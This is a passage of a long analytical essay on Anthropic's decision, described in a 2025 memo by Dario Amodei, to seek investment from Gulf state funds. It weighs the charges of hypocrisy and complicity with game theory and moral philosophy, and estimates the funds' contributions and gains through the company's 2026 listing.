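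Amodei made these promises to employees in a message he did not publish, and nothing suggests that they are legally binding. The passages WIRED quoted set no limit on how much of Anthropic the Gulf funds may own. They also include no promise to disclose the terms of the investment, or to stop taking the funds' money if their soft power grew.

### What remains unknown

Without the full text, outsiders cannot tell whether Amodei specified which requests he would refuse or said how much money Anthropic needed. Either detail would make his promises much easier to judge. The staff's replies are also unknown. They would be useful evidence, because the staff knew better than any journalist what the company had led them to expect. The podcast's host asked Amodei about Bankman-Fried and about competing with richer companies, but not about the memo. In June 2026 Anthropic declined to comment to The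 Intercept.

The role of the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust is also unclear. Directors normally have to approve a sale of new shares, so the board presumably agreed to the later rounds. No public account shows whether directors or trustees debated taking Gulf money before Amodei announced the decision, or whether anyone objected.

Nobody outside the company knows whether it also still refused Saudi money. The published passages neither repeat the exclusion nor withdraw it. On the tour in October 2025, Amodei and other senior executives met political and business leaders in Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait, according to Investing.com's *Anthropic in funding talks with Abu Dhabi’s MGX, others in Middle East* (2025). When Semafor listed the Gulf's holdings in AI companies in June 2026, it named MGX and QIA as investors in Anthropic, and HUMAIN, the Saudi company, only as a backer of xAI.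 Anthropic may have kept its rule against Saudi money, or the two sides may not have reached a deal.

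## Is it consistent to oppose a practice and then join it?

In the narrow sense, someone who wants a law against a practice but fails to get it can follow the practice without contradicting themselves. In February 2012, Barack Obama's re-election campaign began to help a super PAC, a political group that may raise unlimited donations, although Obama had condemned the court ruling that made such groups possible. His campaign manager argued that Democrats could not fight the election under stricter rules than Republicans. The decision disappointed some of Obama's supporters, but it didn't contradict his objection to the ruling.

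Amodei's reply to the charge of hypocrisy has the same form, and it shows at most that Anthropic has not contradicted itself. To justify seeking the money, he also needs to show that a refusal by Anthropic alone would have achieved too little to be worth going without it. Most of the public argument in the summer of 2025 was about whether Anthropic had contradicted itself and did not address this second question.

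### The reaction in July and August 2025

Tangermann's article was the most hostile. It contrasted the memo with Claude's "constitution", the principles Anthropic used to train the model, some of which were based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Anthropic had trained its chatbot to favour freedom and equality, and was about to seek money from governments that restrict both. Tangermann attributed this to weakness, writing that Amodei "simply can't let his conscience win". But the article also described the AI industry as "caught between a rock and a hard place", which is close to Amodei's excuse.

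The Decoder accused Anthropic of inconsistency by quoting Amodei's earlier essay on democracies. Kurko made the same accusation more gently, calling the dilemma "troubling, but potentially unavoidable" and doubting that Anthropic could keep its standards without falling behind.

Nine days after the memo, Big Technology published a profile of Amodei in which he criticised OpenAI's leaders. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company's decisions on partnerships, model releases and funding had "become standard across the industry, including at Anthropic". The spokesperson did not mention the Gulf, but the remark shows how a rival can defend its own conduct by pointing to Anthropic's.

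Few published pieces defended the memo. The most sympathetic was two sentences in *27 July 2025*, a weekly newsletter by the technology analyst Benedict Evans. Evans (2025) called it "a race for capital" in which Amodei could not fall behind if others were willing to take the money. This explains the decision more than it defends it, because Evans did not ask what a refusal might have achieved. He also wrote that Anthropic had previously ruled out such investors on human rights grounds, but the only reported reason for excluding Saudi Arabia was national security. This mistake makes Amodei's change of position look bigger than it was.

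Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, reported the memo in one sentence without comment. Critics on AI safety forums complained more broadly that Anthropic had drifted from cautious research towards commercial products, and Gulf money was at most a small part of their complaint.

None of these articles quotes a current or former employee on the memo. Big Technology interviewed the co-founders Jack Clark and Jared Kaplan, and Jan Leike, who helps lead Anthropic's research on making AI systems follow human intentions, but did not quote any of them on the Gulf. The memo seems to have been the fullest defence of the decision that summer.

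### Two companies and a ban

A small example shows why Amodei's position is consistent. Suppose two AI companies, A and B, can each take money from an authoritarian government. A company that takes the money gains 3, because it can buy more computing power. It also causes a harm of 2 to each company, itself included, perhaps because the government gains influence over their industry.

| | B abstains | B takes the money |
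|---|---|---|
| **A abstains** | A gets 0, B gets 0 | A gets −2, B gets 1 |
| **A takes the money** | A gets 1, B gets −2 | A gets −1, B gets −1 |

If B refuses the money, A gets 1 by taking it and 0 by refusing. If B takes the money, A gets −1 by taking it too and −2 by refusing. Taking is better for A by 1 in both cases, and the same is true for B. So both take the money and get −1 each, though they would have gotten 0 each if both had refused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

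A ban would move both companies from −1 to 0, so Company A can sincerely campaign for one and still take the money if the campaign fails. Its preferences stay the same. It would most like to be the only company to take the money, but no ban would allow that. It prefers nobody taking the money to everybody taking it, and it would least like to be the only company that refuses.

The result doesn't depend on these numbers. If the gain is *g* and each taker inflicts a harm of *h* on every company, a company does better by taking the money whenever *g* is greater than *h*. With two companies, both prefer a ban whenever *g* is less than 2*h*. With more companies, the ban becomes more valuable, but each company's reason to take the money stays the same. With the original numbers, if five companies all took the money, each would end up with −7, and a company that refused alone would end up with −8.

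The example fits Anthropic's position on data centres better than its position on investment. The company had lobbied for limits on hardware and lost, and Amodei still proposed not to build data centres in the Gulf. But Anthropic does not seem to have asked anyone to stop AI companies from selling shares to Gulf funds.

This makes it easier to clear Anthropic of inconsistency than Amodei's own argument suggests, as the company had never publicly tried to ban the practice it was joining. It also weakens his excuse that Anthropic fought the practice and lost, because the company mostly fought a different one. Amodei could reply that chips, data centres and investment were all part of one race for Gulf favour, and this has some merit, since OpenAI's deals in Abu Dhabi involved all three. But he insists in the memo on separating money from hardware, which limits how much this reply can help him.

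### What refusing alone might be worth

Now suppose that company A's refusal preserves something worth *v*, such as a norm against taking the money or A's credibility when it lobbies for a ban. If B takes the money, A gets −2 + *v* by refusing and −1 by taking it, so refusing is better if *v* is more than 1.

The threshold is 1 rather than 3 because a company that takes the money also suffers from the harm it adds. In general, *v* must exceed the company's net gain from taking the money, *g* − *h*.

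The threshold rises if a rival would take whatever A refused. Suppose B took A's share as well as its own and did twice the harm. A would then get −4 + *v* by refusing and −1 by taking the money, so *v* would have to exceed 3. People who defend a decision by saying someone else would have done it usually have this situation in mind.

The claim does not describe the Gulf in 2025 well. QIA and MGX were very large funds that had already backed Anthropic's rivals, so there is little reason to think that money Anthropic refused would have gone to OpenAI or xAI instead. The claim is more plausible about the enrichment of rulers, who would have invested the same money elsewhere and earned some return. But few other investments would have matched MGX's $20 billion paper gain.

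The threshold falls if the company counts harm to outsiders. The example counts only harm to the two companies, but the people with the most to lose from richer authoritarian governments are those who live under them. Suppose each company that takes the money also does a harm of 2 to outsiders, and A cares about this as much as about its own losses. Taking the money still improves A's own result by 1, but the harm to outsiders outweighs that gain, so A should refuse even if *v* is zero.

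A company whose legal purpose is to benefit humanity can hardly leave outsiders out of the calculation. Amodei would presumably answer that outsiders also gain when a careful company stays at the frontier, so the benefit of the money is also larger than 3. That answer is coherent, but it depends on how much the money helped Anthropic stay at the frontier and how much safer that makes the world.

Amodei's theory of a "race to the top" implies that *v* could be substantial in practice. In his July podcast interview, he said that people at other companies could point to the Responsible Scaling Policy when they argued for something similar with their own leaders, and that Anthropic's example "gave those people permission", according to The Singju Post's transcript.

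The same thing could have happened with Gulf money. An employee at another AI company who disliked a deal with Abu Dhabi could have pointed out that Anthropic managed without one. After the memo, the employee could no longer make that argument, and supporters of the deal could cite Anthropic as a precedent.

Amodei may be overestimating the power of example. Dubach argues in *Two Anthropics* that similar safety policies at rival companies do not prove Anthropic's influence, because pressure from regulators could have led all of them to adopt such policies. If this is right, *v* was probably small and the case for taking the money is stronger. But it would also weaken one of Anthropic's main reasons for building frontier models, which is that its example improves its competitors' behaviour. Amodei can't easily claim that the industry follows his company's example on safety policies but would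 ignore its example on investment.

Amodei's best answer is that a safety policy can be fairly cheap to copy, while refusing Gulf capital could cost a company billions of dollars, and rivals are less likely to imitate an expensive sacrifice. OpenAI and xAI had also already taken Gulf money, so a refusal in July 2025 could not have kept them out. It might have influenced their later rounds or the choices of smaller companies, but I would not expect much. I would put the norm's value well below what Amodei's theory suggests, though above zero.

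A refusal can also help a company internally. Amodei called his refusal to match Meta's pay offers "a unifying moment for the company", according to The Singju Post. In the published passages of the memo, he says a lot about the drawbacks of refusing Gulf money but little about the possible benefits.

### Does joining weaken the case for a ban?

Anthropic's credibility in Washington may have mattered more than the norm. The company spent $910,000 on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2025, compared with OpenAI's $620,000, according to the issue of Transformer that covered the memo. These sums are tiny next to a funding round, but a single change to the export rules could affect hundreds of thousands of chips.

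When a company that takes Gulf money warns officials about authoritarian governments, its opponents can easily reply that it doesn't believe its own warnings. The company may also want a ban less once it has investors who would dislike one, perhaps without anyone there noticing or intending the change.

The best reply is that joining can make an advocate more believable, because a company that asks for a rule that would cost it money is much harder to accuse of self-interest. While only its rivals had Gulf money, Anthropic's demands for restrictions could look like an attempt to hold them back. Amodei already faced similar accusations. According to Big Technology, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Amodei believed that AI was so frightening that "only they should do it", and an Nvidia spokesperson complained of lobbying for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies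 that ask for them. Amodei called Huang's remark an "outrageous lie".

This reply works only if the company does ask for such a rule. Anthropic could, for example, have called for a cap on the stakes that authoritarian governments may hold in any frontier AI company, including itself, or for a duty to disclose them. Its public comments on the government's AI plan that month were about chip exports, and limits on those would have affected it little because it had no data centres in the Gulf. Its case on chips was therefore about as strong as before, though more embarrassing to make. On foreign ownership, it did not use the one advantage that joining had given it, which was that it could argue for a rule that would also restrict itself.

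Amodei also told the podcast that "it helps to be a powerful commercial competitor" if a company wants to set an example. By this argument, a larger Anthropic, funded partly by Gulf money, would have more influence over the industry and perhaps over Congress. That may be true, but the same argument supports taking almost any money from almost anyone, so a company needs some other reason to decide which money to refuse.

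### Where the reasoning stops

If a company may do whatever its rivals do once it has tried to get the practice banned, the least scrupulous company sets the limits for the whole industry. Every other company can follow it at each step, even while regretting it.

In the example of the two companies, if the harm to each rises from 2 to 4, a company that takes the money gains 3 and loses 4 by its own action, so it should refuse whatever its rival does. Amodei can therefore consistently say that a rival's conduct excuses moderate harm but not severe harm. He drew the line at hardware, and a reader can think that is the wrong place for it without finding him inconsistent.

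The difficulty is that the company estimates the harm itself, when it most wants the money. A limit is more convincing if the company fixes it in advance, makes it public and doesn't tie it to what competitors do. Amodei's position on data centres doesn't depend on competitors, and he probably fixed it in advance, but he did not publish it.

On the podcast he applied similar reasoning to the speed of AI development. If one company slowed down, he said, "that doesn't stop all the other companies", or America's adversaries. But according to The Singju Post's transcript, he would call for everyone to stop building models if they became much more powerful while the methods for controlling them stayed the same, though he doubted that China would listen. He did not say in the interview that Anthropic would stop alone, which matters to anyone who fears that this reasoning could always justify continuing.

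The political philosopher Adam Swift suggested a stricter test in *How Not to Be a Hypocrite* (2003), a book about parents who would like to abolish private schools but send their children to one. Swift argued that these parents need not be hypocrites, because choosing a school under the existing rules is separate from voting on what the rules should be. In his view, a parent may go private if the available state schools are not good enough, but not simply because the private school is better.

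Applied to Anthropic, Swift's test would allow Gulf money if the company could not do its job without it, and forbid it if the money only made the job easier. Amodei's forecast that staying at the frontier would be "substantially harder" falls between the two. He would probably say that a frontier company can't separate harder from impossible, because a small disadvantage one year becomes a large one the next. The parents Swift discusses have a similar worry, since places at good universities are limited and a child from a merely adequate school may not get one.

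### Taking part in a wrong that would happen anyway

Some critics would reject all this arithmetic. They think it can be wrong to take part in something even when refusing would change nothing.

The best-known example comes from *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973) by the British philosopher Bernard Williams. George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, opposes chemical and biological weapons. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches them. If George refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research more enthusiastically. A utilitarian, who judges actions by their results, would say that George should obviously take the job. Williams doubted that answer. He argued that each of us is specially responsible for our own actions, and that a theory that treats George as merely a means to the best result ignores his deepest commitments.

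Anthropic's case for existing is much like the older colleague's advice. The company argues that powerful AI is coming anyway, so it is better for careful people to build it. Someone who accepts that argument has already sided against Williams, and will find it odd to start worrying about moral purity when Anthropic chooses its investors. Critics who reject the argument probably objected to Anthropic long before the memo.

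Amodei has not always reasoned like the colleague. In the podcast interview, the host pointed out that OpenAI was going to keep building AI after Amodei left in 2020, and asked why he hadn't stayed to make the work safer. Amodei agreed that it would keep going, but said that someone who works for insincere leaders is "just contributing to something bad", however much they achieve technically. In that case he thought that taking part mattered in itself, or at least that staying would have done no good. He could fairly add that OpenAI's leaders controlled his work, whereas a shareholder with no say over Anthropic would not.

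Jonathan Glover, another British philosopher, was more sympathetic to judging acts by their results. His 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* includes a story about a hundred armed bandits who raid a village. On the first raid, each bandit eats one villager's lunch. On the second, each takes one bean from each of the hundred bowls. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit can say that he harmed nobody, yet the villagers go as hungry as before. Glover concluded that a tiny share of a large harm still counts.

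Glover's principle applies to Anthropic's part in enriching the Gulf's rulers. They were already very rich, and no single investment will change how they govern, but many companies can say the same. The principle counts each company's share of the harm even if nobody could detect it. It also makes that share small, so a large enough benefit could outweigh it. Glover was less sympathetic to people who refuse to take part only to keep their own hands clean when the same harm will certainly happen without them.

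The American philosopher Christopher Kutz went further in *Complicity* (2000). He discusses the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945, in which so many aircraft took part that no single crew made much difference to the result. Kutz holds that the crews were still accountable for it, because each of them intentionally joined in a common project. On his view, accountability depends on whether someone means to do their part in what the group does.

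Anthropic does fairly well by Kutz's standard. It sold shares to a fund controlled by the people who run the Emirati government, but it did not join them in spying on or jailing anyone and, as far as anyone knows, did not want them to. The charge would be much more serious if a security agency used Claude for surveillance with the company's knowledge, because Anthropic would then be supplying a tool used to commit the wrong.

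Chiara Lepora, a doctor who had worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the political philosopher Robert Goodin treat complicity as a matter of degree. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), they ask how bad the main wrong is, how much the accomplice contributes and knows, and whether the accomplice shares the wrongdoer's purpose. They discuss the aid effort in the refugee camps that formed after the 1994 Rwandan genocide. Some of the killers controlled the camps and diverted supplies, so aid workers who fed refugees also helped the killers. Some agencies left and others stayed. Lepora and Goodin argue that an agency can be complicit and still be right to stay, if it does enough good and cannot do that good with less complicity.

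This seems to me the most useful of these accounts for judging the memo, because neither side can use it to settle the question quickly. Anthropic knew that it would probably enrich dictators, so it can't plead ignorance. Its contribution to their power was small, and it didn't share their aims. Whether taking the money was justified depends on whether Anthropic could have raised it elsewhere, just as the aid agencies had to ask whether they could feed the refugees without also feeding the killers.

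### Anthropic's own part in the race

Amodei wrote about the race for Gulf money as something that had happened to Anthropic, but he helped to make frontier models so expensive that AI companies need that money. At OpenAI he led the work on GPT-3, the large language model released in 2020. According to Big Technology, the project used 50% to 60% of the company's computing power and scaled up the previous model a hundredfold. Anthropic then entered the same competition. At its first developer conference, in May 2025, Amodei said that new models would arrive more often and that "the pace is increasing".

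In the example's terms, Anthropic helped set the gain at 3. Money is so valuable to an AI company because its rivals are spending heavily on the next model, and Anthropic is one of those rivals for the other companies.

Amodei has three possible replies. One is that the race for Gulf capital was separate from the race to build larger models, and Anthropic did not start it. He would be right that Anthropic did not start it, since OpenAI and xAI had Gulf backing first, but the race for capital grew out of the race to build larger models.

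Someone else might have scaled up language models if he hadn't, as he could also argue, but perhaps later. Big Technology notes that researchers at Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and that Google mostly left it unused while OpenAI started building with it. If the company with the most money and the original idea was in no hurry, the people who did hurry probably made the race start sooner.

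The last and best reply is that even if Anthropic helped cause the problem, it still had to choose in July 2025 between taking the money and refusing it, and its past did not change the results of either choice. That is a good argument about what to do, but a poor defence against blame. Criminal law often treats the two questions differently. In many places, people who recklessly cause an emergency can't fully rely on the defence that they had to break the law to escape it. Besides regretting its part, a company in that position should be willing to give up more than its rivals to get the practice banned, and by that standard $910,000 in lobbying spending for a quarter is not very much.

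## Did Anthropic need the money?

Amodei predicted that it would be "substantially harder to stay on the frontier" without Gulf capital. His forecast combines two claims, that Anthropic needed a great deal of new money and that it needed the money from the Gulf. Hardly anyone disputes the first. The second depends on how much other investors would have put in, and at what price. It also depends on the date, because Amodei had to decide in July 2025, before Anthropic became one of the most valuable companies in the world.

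### What Amodei could know in July 2025

Anthropic had last raised money in March 2025, when it raised $3.5 billion at a valuation of $61.5 billion. Some investors found the price hard to accept, according to *How Three Investors Turned Early Anthropic Bets Into a 15x IPO Windfall* (Faisal, 2026). Notable Capital, a venture firm that mostly backs very young companies, put about a tenth of the American part of its fund into the round. It had never invested at close to that valuation in 25 years. Anthropic was still well behind OpenAI, and DeepSeek had released its R1 model only weeks earlier.

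Anthropic's sales were growing very fast, but its costs were still higher. Anthropic (2025) put its run-rate revenue (what it would earn in a year at its current pace) at about $1 billion in January and over $5 billion in August. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), which goes through the papers for Anthropic's stock market listing, reports that the company spent about $2.51 on computing for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025. It used up $1.5 billion of cash in the first half of the year.

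At that rate the March round alone would have lasted 14 months, so Anthropic was not about to run out of money when Amodei wrote the memo. He was concerned about the cost of later models. At Alexander's prices, the five gigawatts that Anthropic expected a single frontier model to need by 2027 would cost between $50 billion and $100 billion to build. Anthropic could rent that capacity, but data centre owners want to know that a tenant can keep paying for years.

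OpenAI announced a round of up to $40 billion in the same month that Anthropic raised $3.5 billion. The round valued OpenAI at $300 billion, and MGX was a major investor, as The National noted. Anyone comparing the two companies that summer could reasonably have worried about Anthropic.

Other investors were already offering Anthropic much better terms. By mid-August it was close to a deal that valued it at $170 billion, nearly three times its March valuation, and Amodei probably knew of some of this interest when he wrote to staff. But Anthropic then expected to raise only $3 billion to $5 billion, so the "many billions" he hoped to get from the Gulf could have doubled the round. His forecast was sensible if he thought other investors would supply only about $5 billion, but he was overstating the need if he expected them to offer more.

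### The rounds that followed

Anthropic raised $13 billion in September and named 22 investors. The investment firm ICONIQ led the round, with Fidelity and Lightspeed as co-leaders. Anthropic called the other 19 investors "significant", including the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), Singapore's state fund GIC and the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan. It did not disclose how much any of them invested.

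MGX played a more prominent role in the February 2026 round, which it co-led with four other firms, according to EnterpriseAM. Two days before the announcement, Bloomberg Law's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic's $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) reported that MGX was in talks to provide "hundreds of millions of dollars". This is the only public indication of how much a Gulf fund invested in any of these rounds. It comes from unnamed sources, and the final sum may have differed.

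| Date | Raised | Valuation | Gulf state funds | Size of their purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | None known | |
| September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | QIA | Undisclosed |
| February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | MGX (co-leader), QIA | MGX reportedly in talks for hundreds of millions; QIA undisclosed |
| May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | MGX, QIA | Undisclosed |
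| November 2026 (listing) | $117.6 billion | About $1.5 trillion at the offer price | MGX, reportedly | Undisclosed |

The figure for the listing combines a public offering and a private sale. In the public offering, Anthropic and some existing shareholders sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). The company received $91.6 billion of the $93.5 billion raised, according to *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026). Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of stock privately at the same price.

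Gulf funds may have supplied roughly 3% to 6% of the $108 billion that Anthropic raised in the three private rounds. For the higher figure, suppose that QIA paid about $600 million in September, which is an equal split among the 22 named investors. Suppose that MGX then paid $900 million in February, near the top of "hundreds of millions", that QIA matched it, and that both funds increased their purchases in proportion to the larger round in May, to about $2 billion each. These purchases total $6.4 billion, or about 6%. If every purchase was half that size, the share was 3%.

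If the higher estimate is correct, Amodei was right that the Gulf would provide "many billions" without conditions, or at least none that anyone has reported. But reaching that total took three rounds and ten months, and by then Gulf money was a small part of what Anthropic was raising.

### Working back from MGX's gain

MGX's paper gain of about $20 billion at the first day's close seems to contradict this estimate, because an investor that put in hundreds of millions of dollars in February could not have made nearly that much.

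The offer price of $83 valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic raises $107.3bn in the biggest IPO ever*. This is a fully diluted figure, which means that it includes shares the company may still have to issue, for example to staff with stock options. On the same basis, a price of $97.17 implies about $1.76 trillion. (The lower figure of $1.3 trillion in Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, probably leaves those shares out.)

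So Anthropic was worth about 4.6 times as much as in February, but an investor from February had only about 3.9 times its money, because Anthropic issued many new shares between February and November and each old share became a smaller part of the company. Investors in the May round paid $65 billion for part of a company valued at $965 billion, so the older shares were worth $900 billion, or 2.4 times the February valuation. The share price then rose another 65% between May and the first day's close. A $500 million purchase in February would therefore have gained about $1.5 billion, rather than the $1.8 billion implied by the rise in Anthropic's valuation.

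The 65% depends on whether Anthropic split each share into ten before the listing. Forge, a marketplace for private shares, gives the May price as $589.01 on its *Anthropic stock* page, but Stanciuc puts the $83 offer price 41% above what investors paid in May. Both can be right only if the split happened, which would make the May price $58.90.

If MGX made the larger purchases assumed above, it would have gained about $2.6 billion on its February shares and $1.3 billion on its May shares. It also bought shares in the listing, as Varghese reports, but those had gained only 17% by the close. Roughly $16 billion of the gain must have come from other sources.

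The most likely source is the 16.6 million shares that ATIC, the Abu Dhabi company, bought from FTX for $500 million. After a ten-for-one split, these would be 166 million shares worth $16.1 billion at $97.17 each, a gain of $15.6 billion.

Hussain Sajwani's stake offers a check on the split. He bought 1.67 million shares from FTX at the same price as ATIC. Forbes values his whole holding at $1.9 billion and attributes nearly three-quarters of it to FTX, according to Gulf News. This comes to about $840 for each original share, ten times the offer price. (Sajwani himself says that his stake is worth $3 billion.)

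No public source confirms that ATIC's shares passed to MGX, but the circumstances are consistent with a transfer. Mubadala, the reported buyer in 2024, co-founded MGX. Varghese reports that MGX already held a stake when it co-led the February round, and Bloomberg Law described the February talks as "adding to its commitment". Yet EnterpriseAM wrote that QIA had been the only known Middle Eastern backer before that round. MGX could have held shares unnoticed if they came from another Abu Dhabi fund. The close match between the sums is a little suspect because the February and May purchases are guesses, but $15.6 billion is a fixed amount that would explain most of the gain.

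MGX could instead have bought a large stake from existing shareholders in late 2025. At around the September valuation, it would have needed to spend about $2.5 billion to gain $16 billion by November 2026. A purchase that large could have stayed secret, though journalists were closely following MGX's talks with Anthropic. If Abu Dhabi had also kept ATIC's shares in another fund, its total gain would be about $36 billion.

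If the FTX shares explain the gain, most of MGX's $20 billion comes from a purchase that gave Anthropic no money, so the size of the gain doesn't show that Anthropic depended on MGX. Even if MGX had put another $2.5 billion directly into Anthropic, the Gulf's share of the private rounds would have risen only to about 8%.

### Would other investors have paid instead?

Every round after the memo was larger than reporters had expected. The September round exceeded the August reports by at least $8 billion, and QIA is unlikely to have supplied much of that. In February, Bloomberg Law expected a round of more than $20 billion, and two days later Anthropic announced $30 billion. MGX's reported contribution was a small fraction of the difference.

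The listing gives the clearest evidence of investor demand. Anthropic planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to its prospectus, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Anthropic (2026) later announced a sale of 980 million shares at $83. Institutional investors had ordered about $400 billion of shares, according to Stanciuc. Gulf News, Varghese's newspaper, reported that Bloomberg put the orders at close to seven times the shares then on offer.

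Order books overstate demand because investors who expect to receive only part of their order often ask for more than they want. The books also include the Gulf funds' own orders. But Anthropic could have discarded most of the orders and still sold every share. The seven technology companies in the private sale alone paid four times the higher estimate of what QIA and MGX had put into the three earlier rounds.

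None of this was visible in July 2025, and demand in November 2026 is weak evidence of demand sixteen months earlier. The September round is a better test because it closed six weeks after the memo. If the $600 million estimate is about right, Anthropic could have raised more than $12 billion without QIA's money. That assumes the other investors would not have left with QIA. A large state fund can reassure other investors, but QIA was one of 22 named investors and did not lead the round.

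Anthropic also spent much less than it raised. At the end of June 2026, it held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, out of $141.1 billion raised since its founding, according to Parekh. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that "Anthropic has spent very little money." The company reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge, recorded because notes it had issued that convert into shares rose in value along with the company. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash in the same half-year.

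These figures also give a rough estimate of Anthropic's reserves at the end of 2025. Over the next six months, it received $110.8 billion from investors and lenders, plus the $3.9 billion from operations. Subtracting both from $131.7 billion leaves $17 billion, and the true figure was higher if Anthropic bought equipment in those months. So even with the same spending and none of the September round, it would have ended 2025 with around $4 billion.

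Without the September round, Anthropic would have had only $4 billion, an uncomfortably small reserve for a company in this business, and it might well have cut its spending. But most of the round came from outside the Gulf. Without only QIA's $600 million, Anthropic would still have had over $16 billion.

### Better terms and insurance

A defender of the memo can accept all these figures and still argue that the Gulf funds were worth having, because even a small investor can improve the terms a company gets from other investors. If Anthropic could sell shares to QIA and MGX, its other investors had to compete with them on price.

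The September round shows how much this might be worth. The investors received about 7.1% of Anthropic for their $13 billion. If the company had needed to accept a valuation 5% lower to replace QIA, they would have received about 7.5%. The founders, staff and older shareholders would have given up less than half a percentage point more of the company. That stake was worth more than $600 million even then, so they had good reason to care about it, but giving it up would have had little effect on whether Anthropic could train its next model.

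A better argument for taking Gulf money is that it would insure Anthropic against a downturn. Amodei had no guarantee that investors would stay enthusiastic about AI, and a company that needs tens of billions of dollars can't wait for their enthusiasm to return. Many American venture firms would have pulled back at the same time in a downturn. QIA and the Abu Dhabi funds have oil and gas money and can wait longer for a return. Nothing that happened later refutes this argument, because a downturn can be a real risk even if it never happens.

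The risk was real. Dina reports that the Nasdaq fell 10% in the week Anthropic listed, the index's worst week since the start of the Covid pandemic. Anthropic's shares still finished above the offer price, but a fall of that size a year earlier could have hit a weaker company much harder. Anthropic also has far larger bills to come. It has committed to about $800 billion of computing, according to Parekh, and Mowshowitz expects it to need more.

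Gulf money has its own risks, however. The war with Iran began just over two weeks after Anthropic announced the February round, and a longer war could have given both funds more urgent uses for their money. But both invested again in May.

Anthropic could have waited and approached the Gulf only if other investors turned it down. Since the Gulf money proved unnecessary, waiting would have spared the company the moral compromise of seeking it. But a fund has more soft power over a company that is desperate, and can demand much more from it, perhaps a data centre or early access to models. If Amodei wanted to refuse such demands, he was wise to start while Anthropic could still turn the money down.

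The insurance argument is probably the best case for the decision, but it is weaker than the forecast Amodei gave his staff, because it relies only on the possibility that Anthropic might fall behind if other investors lost interest. Someone who thinks selling shares to "dictators" is a serious wrong could accept the forecast as a justification but not the insurance argument.

Anthropic also got its computing power mainly from companies that had their own reasons to supply it. Amazon and Google, for example, earn money when Anthropic rents their machines. When Anthropic announced the May round, it listed agreements with Amazon for up to five gigawatts and with Google and Broadcom for another five. Together these total up to twice what it had said a single frontier model would need by 2027. Anthropic's place at the frontier depended far more on Amazon, Google and its customers than on QIA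 or MGX. Customers' payments grew from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026.

### How much the decision enriched the Gulf's rulers

Amodei called the enrichment of dictators a "real downside", but MGX's $20 billion, the figure critics will quote, is a poor measure of the effect of his decision. If the FTX shares account for $15.6 billion of that sum, Abu Dhabi would have made most of the money even if Amodei had never written the memo.

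The gains that resulted from his decision are those on the shares Anthropic sold to the two funds afterwards. On the higher estimate of their purchases, MGX gained about $4 billion on its February and May shares. QIA gained about the same on those two rounds, plus another $4 billion on its September shares, which by the first day's close were worth about 7.5 times what it paid. Together, the funds gained about $12 billion on an investment of $6.4 billion. The actual gain could easily be half or twice this estimate, which rests on guesses about the size of each purchase.

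These are paper gains and can change quickly. On the second day of trading, Anthropic's shares fell to $88.91, according to Dina. MGX must have held at least 206 million shares to have gained $20 billion, so it lost at least $1.7 billion that day. MGX may also have to share the remaining gains. *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (Dina, 2026) reports that MGX has raised a fund of nearly $50 billion with help from outside investors, who would share in the profit if that fund holds part of the stake.

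Twelve billion dollars is also about 0.2% of the $5 trillion that Gulf state funds manage. But Anthropic had other buyers and could have sold QIA's shares to one of them. The Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan was listed alongside QIA as an investor in September 2025. If it had bought QIA's part of the round, Anthropic would have received the same amount, and about $4 billion of gains would have gone to retired Canadian teachers instead of the Qatari state.

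Amodei could not have known how large these gains would be, but he was raising money on the prospect that Anthropic would become enormously valuable. As its value rose, the Gulf funds would earn more and Anthropic would have less need of their money.

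## Did the limits on Gulf influence hold?

An investor that supplies a few per cent of a company's money can still gain influence over it, either through contractual rights or because the company hopes for more money later. In the memo, Amodei promised that the Gulf funds would get no such rights, but he worried that the hope of more money might give them soft power anyway. The evidence up to December 2026 mostly suggests that the promise about rights was kept, but there is very little evidence about whether the funds gained soft power.

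### How an investor gets a say

Shareholders elect a company's directors, who appoint the chief executive, so votes are the most obvious form of control. Investors in private companies often negotiate for other rights too, such as naming a director, sending a non-voting observer to board meetings, or vetoing decisions such as a sale of the company. Many also receive regular financial reports, and a few see technical plans. A fund that owns 2% of the shares and has a board observer can therefore know more about the company than a 10% shareholder without one.

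Anthropic has given an investor a board seat before. Yasmin Razavi of the venture firm Spark Capital joined in 2023, when Spark led a funding round. QIA and MGX do not seem to have a board seat or a board observer.

The US government also has to decide which foreign investors only want a return. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the Treasury chairs, reviews foreign purchases for threats to national security, and the president can block them. Its rules define control as the power to decide important matters at a company, even if the investor holds a minority of the shares and never uses that power.

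A 2018 law extended these reviews to some non-controlling stakes in companies that deal in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. Anthropic is probably such a company. CFIUS can review a minority stake in one if the investor gets access to unpublished technical information, a board or observer seat, or a part in decisions about the sensitive technology or data. Voting shares does not count as taking part in those decisions. A Gulf fund could therefore own a small block of voting shares in Anthropic without falling under these rules, as long as it got none of these rights.

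The trade association for American venture capital includes an optional reference to the law behind CFIUS in its model investors' rights agreement (NVCA, 2025). Companies use such clauses to deny foreign investors the rights that would trigger a CFIUS review.

The Trump administration's *America First Investment Policy* of February 2025 set a stricter standard. The administration promised to keep welcoming passive investment from all foreign investors, but it described such investment as shares that carry no votes, board seats or other governance rights and give no private access to technology.

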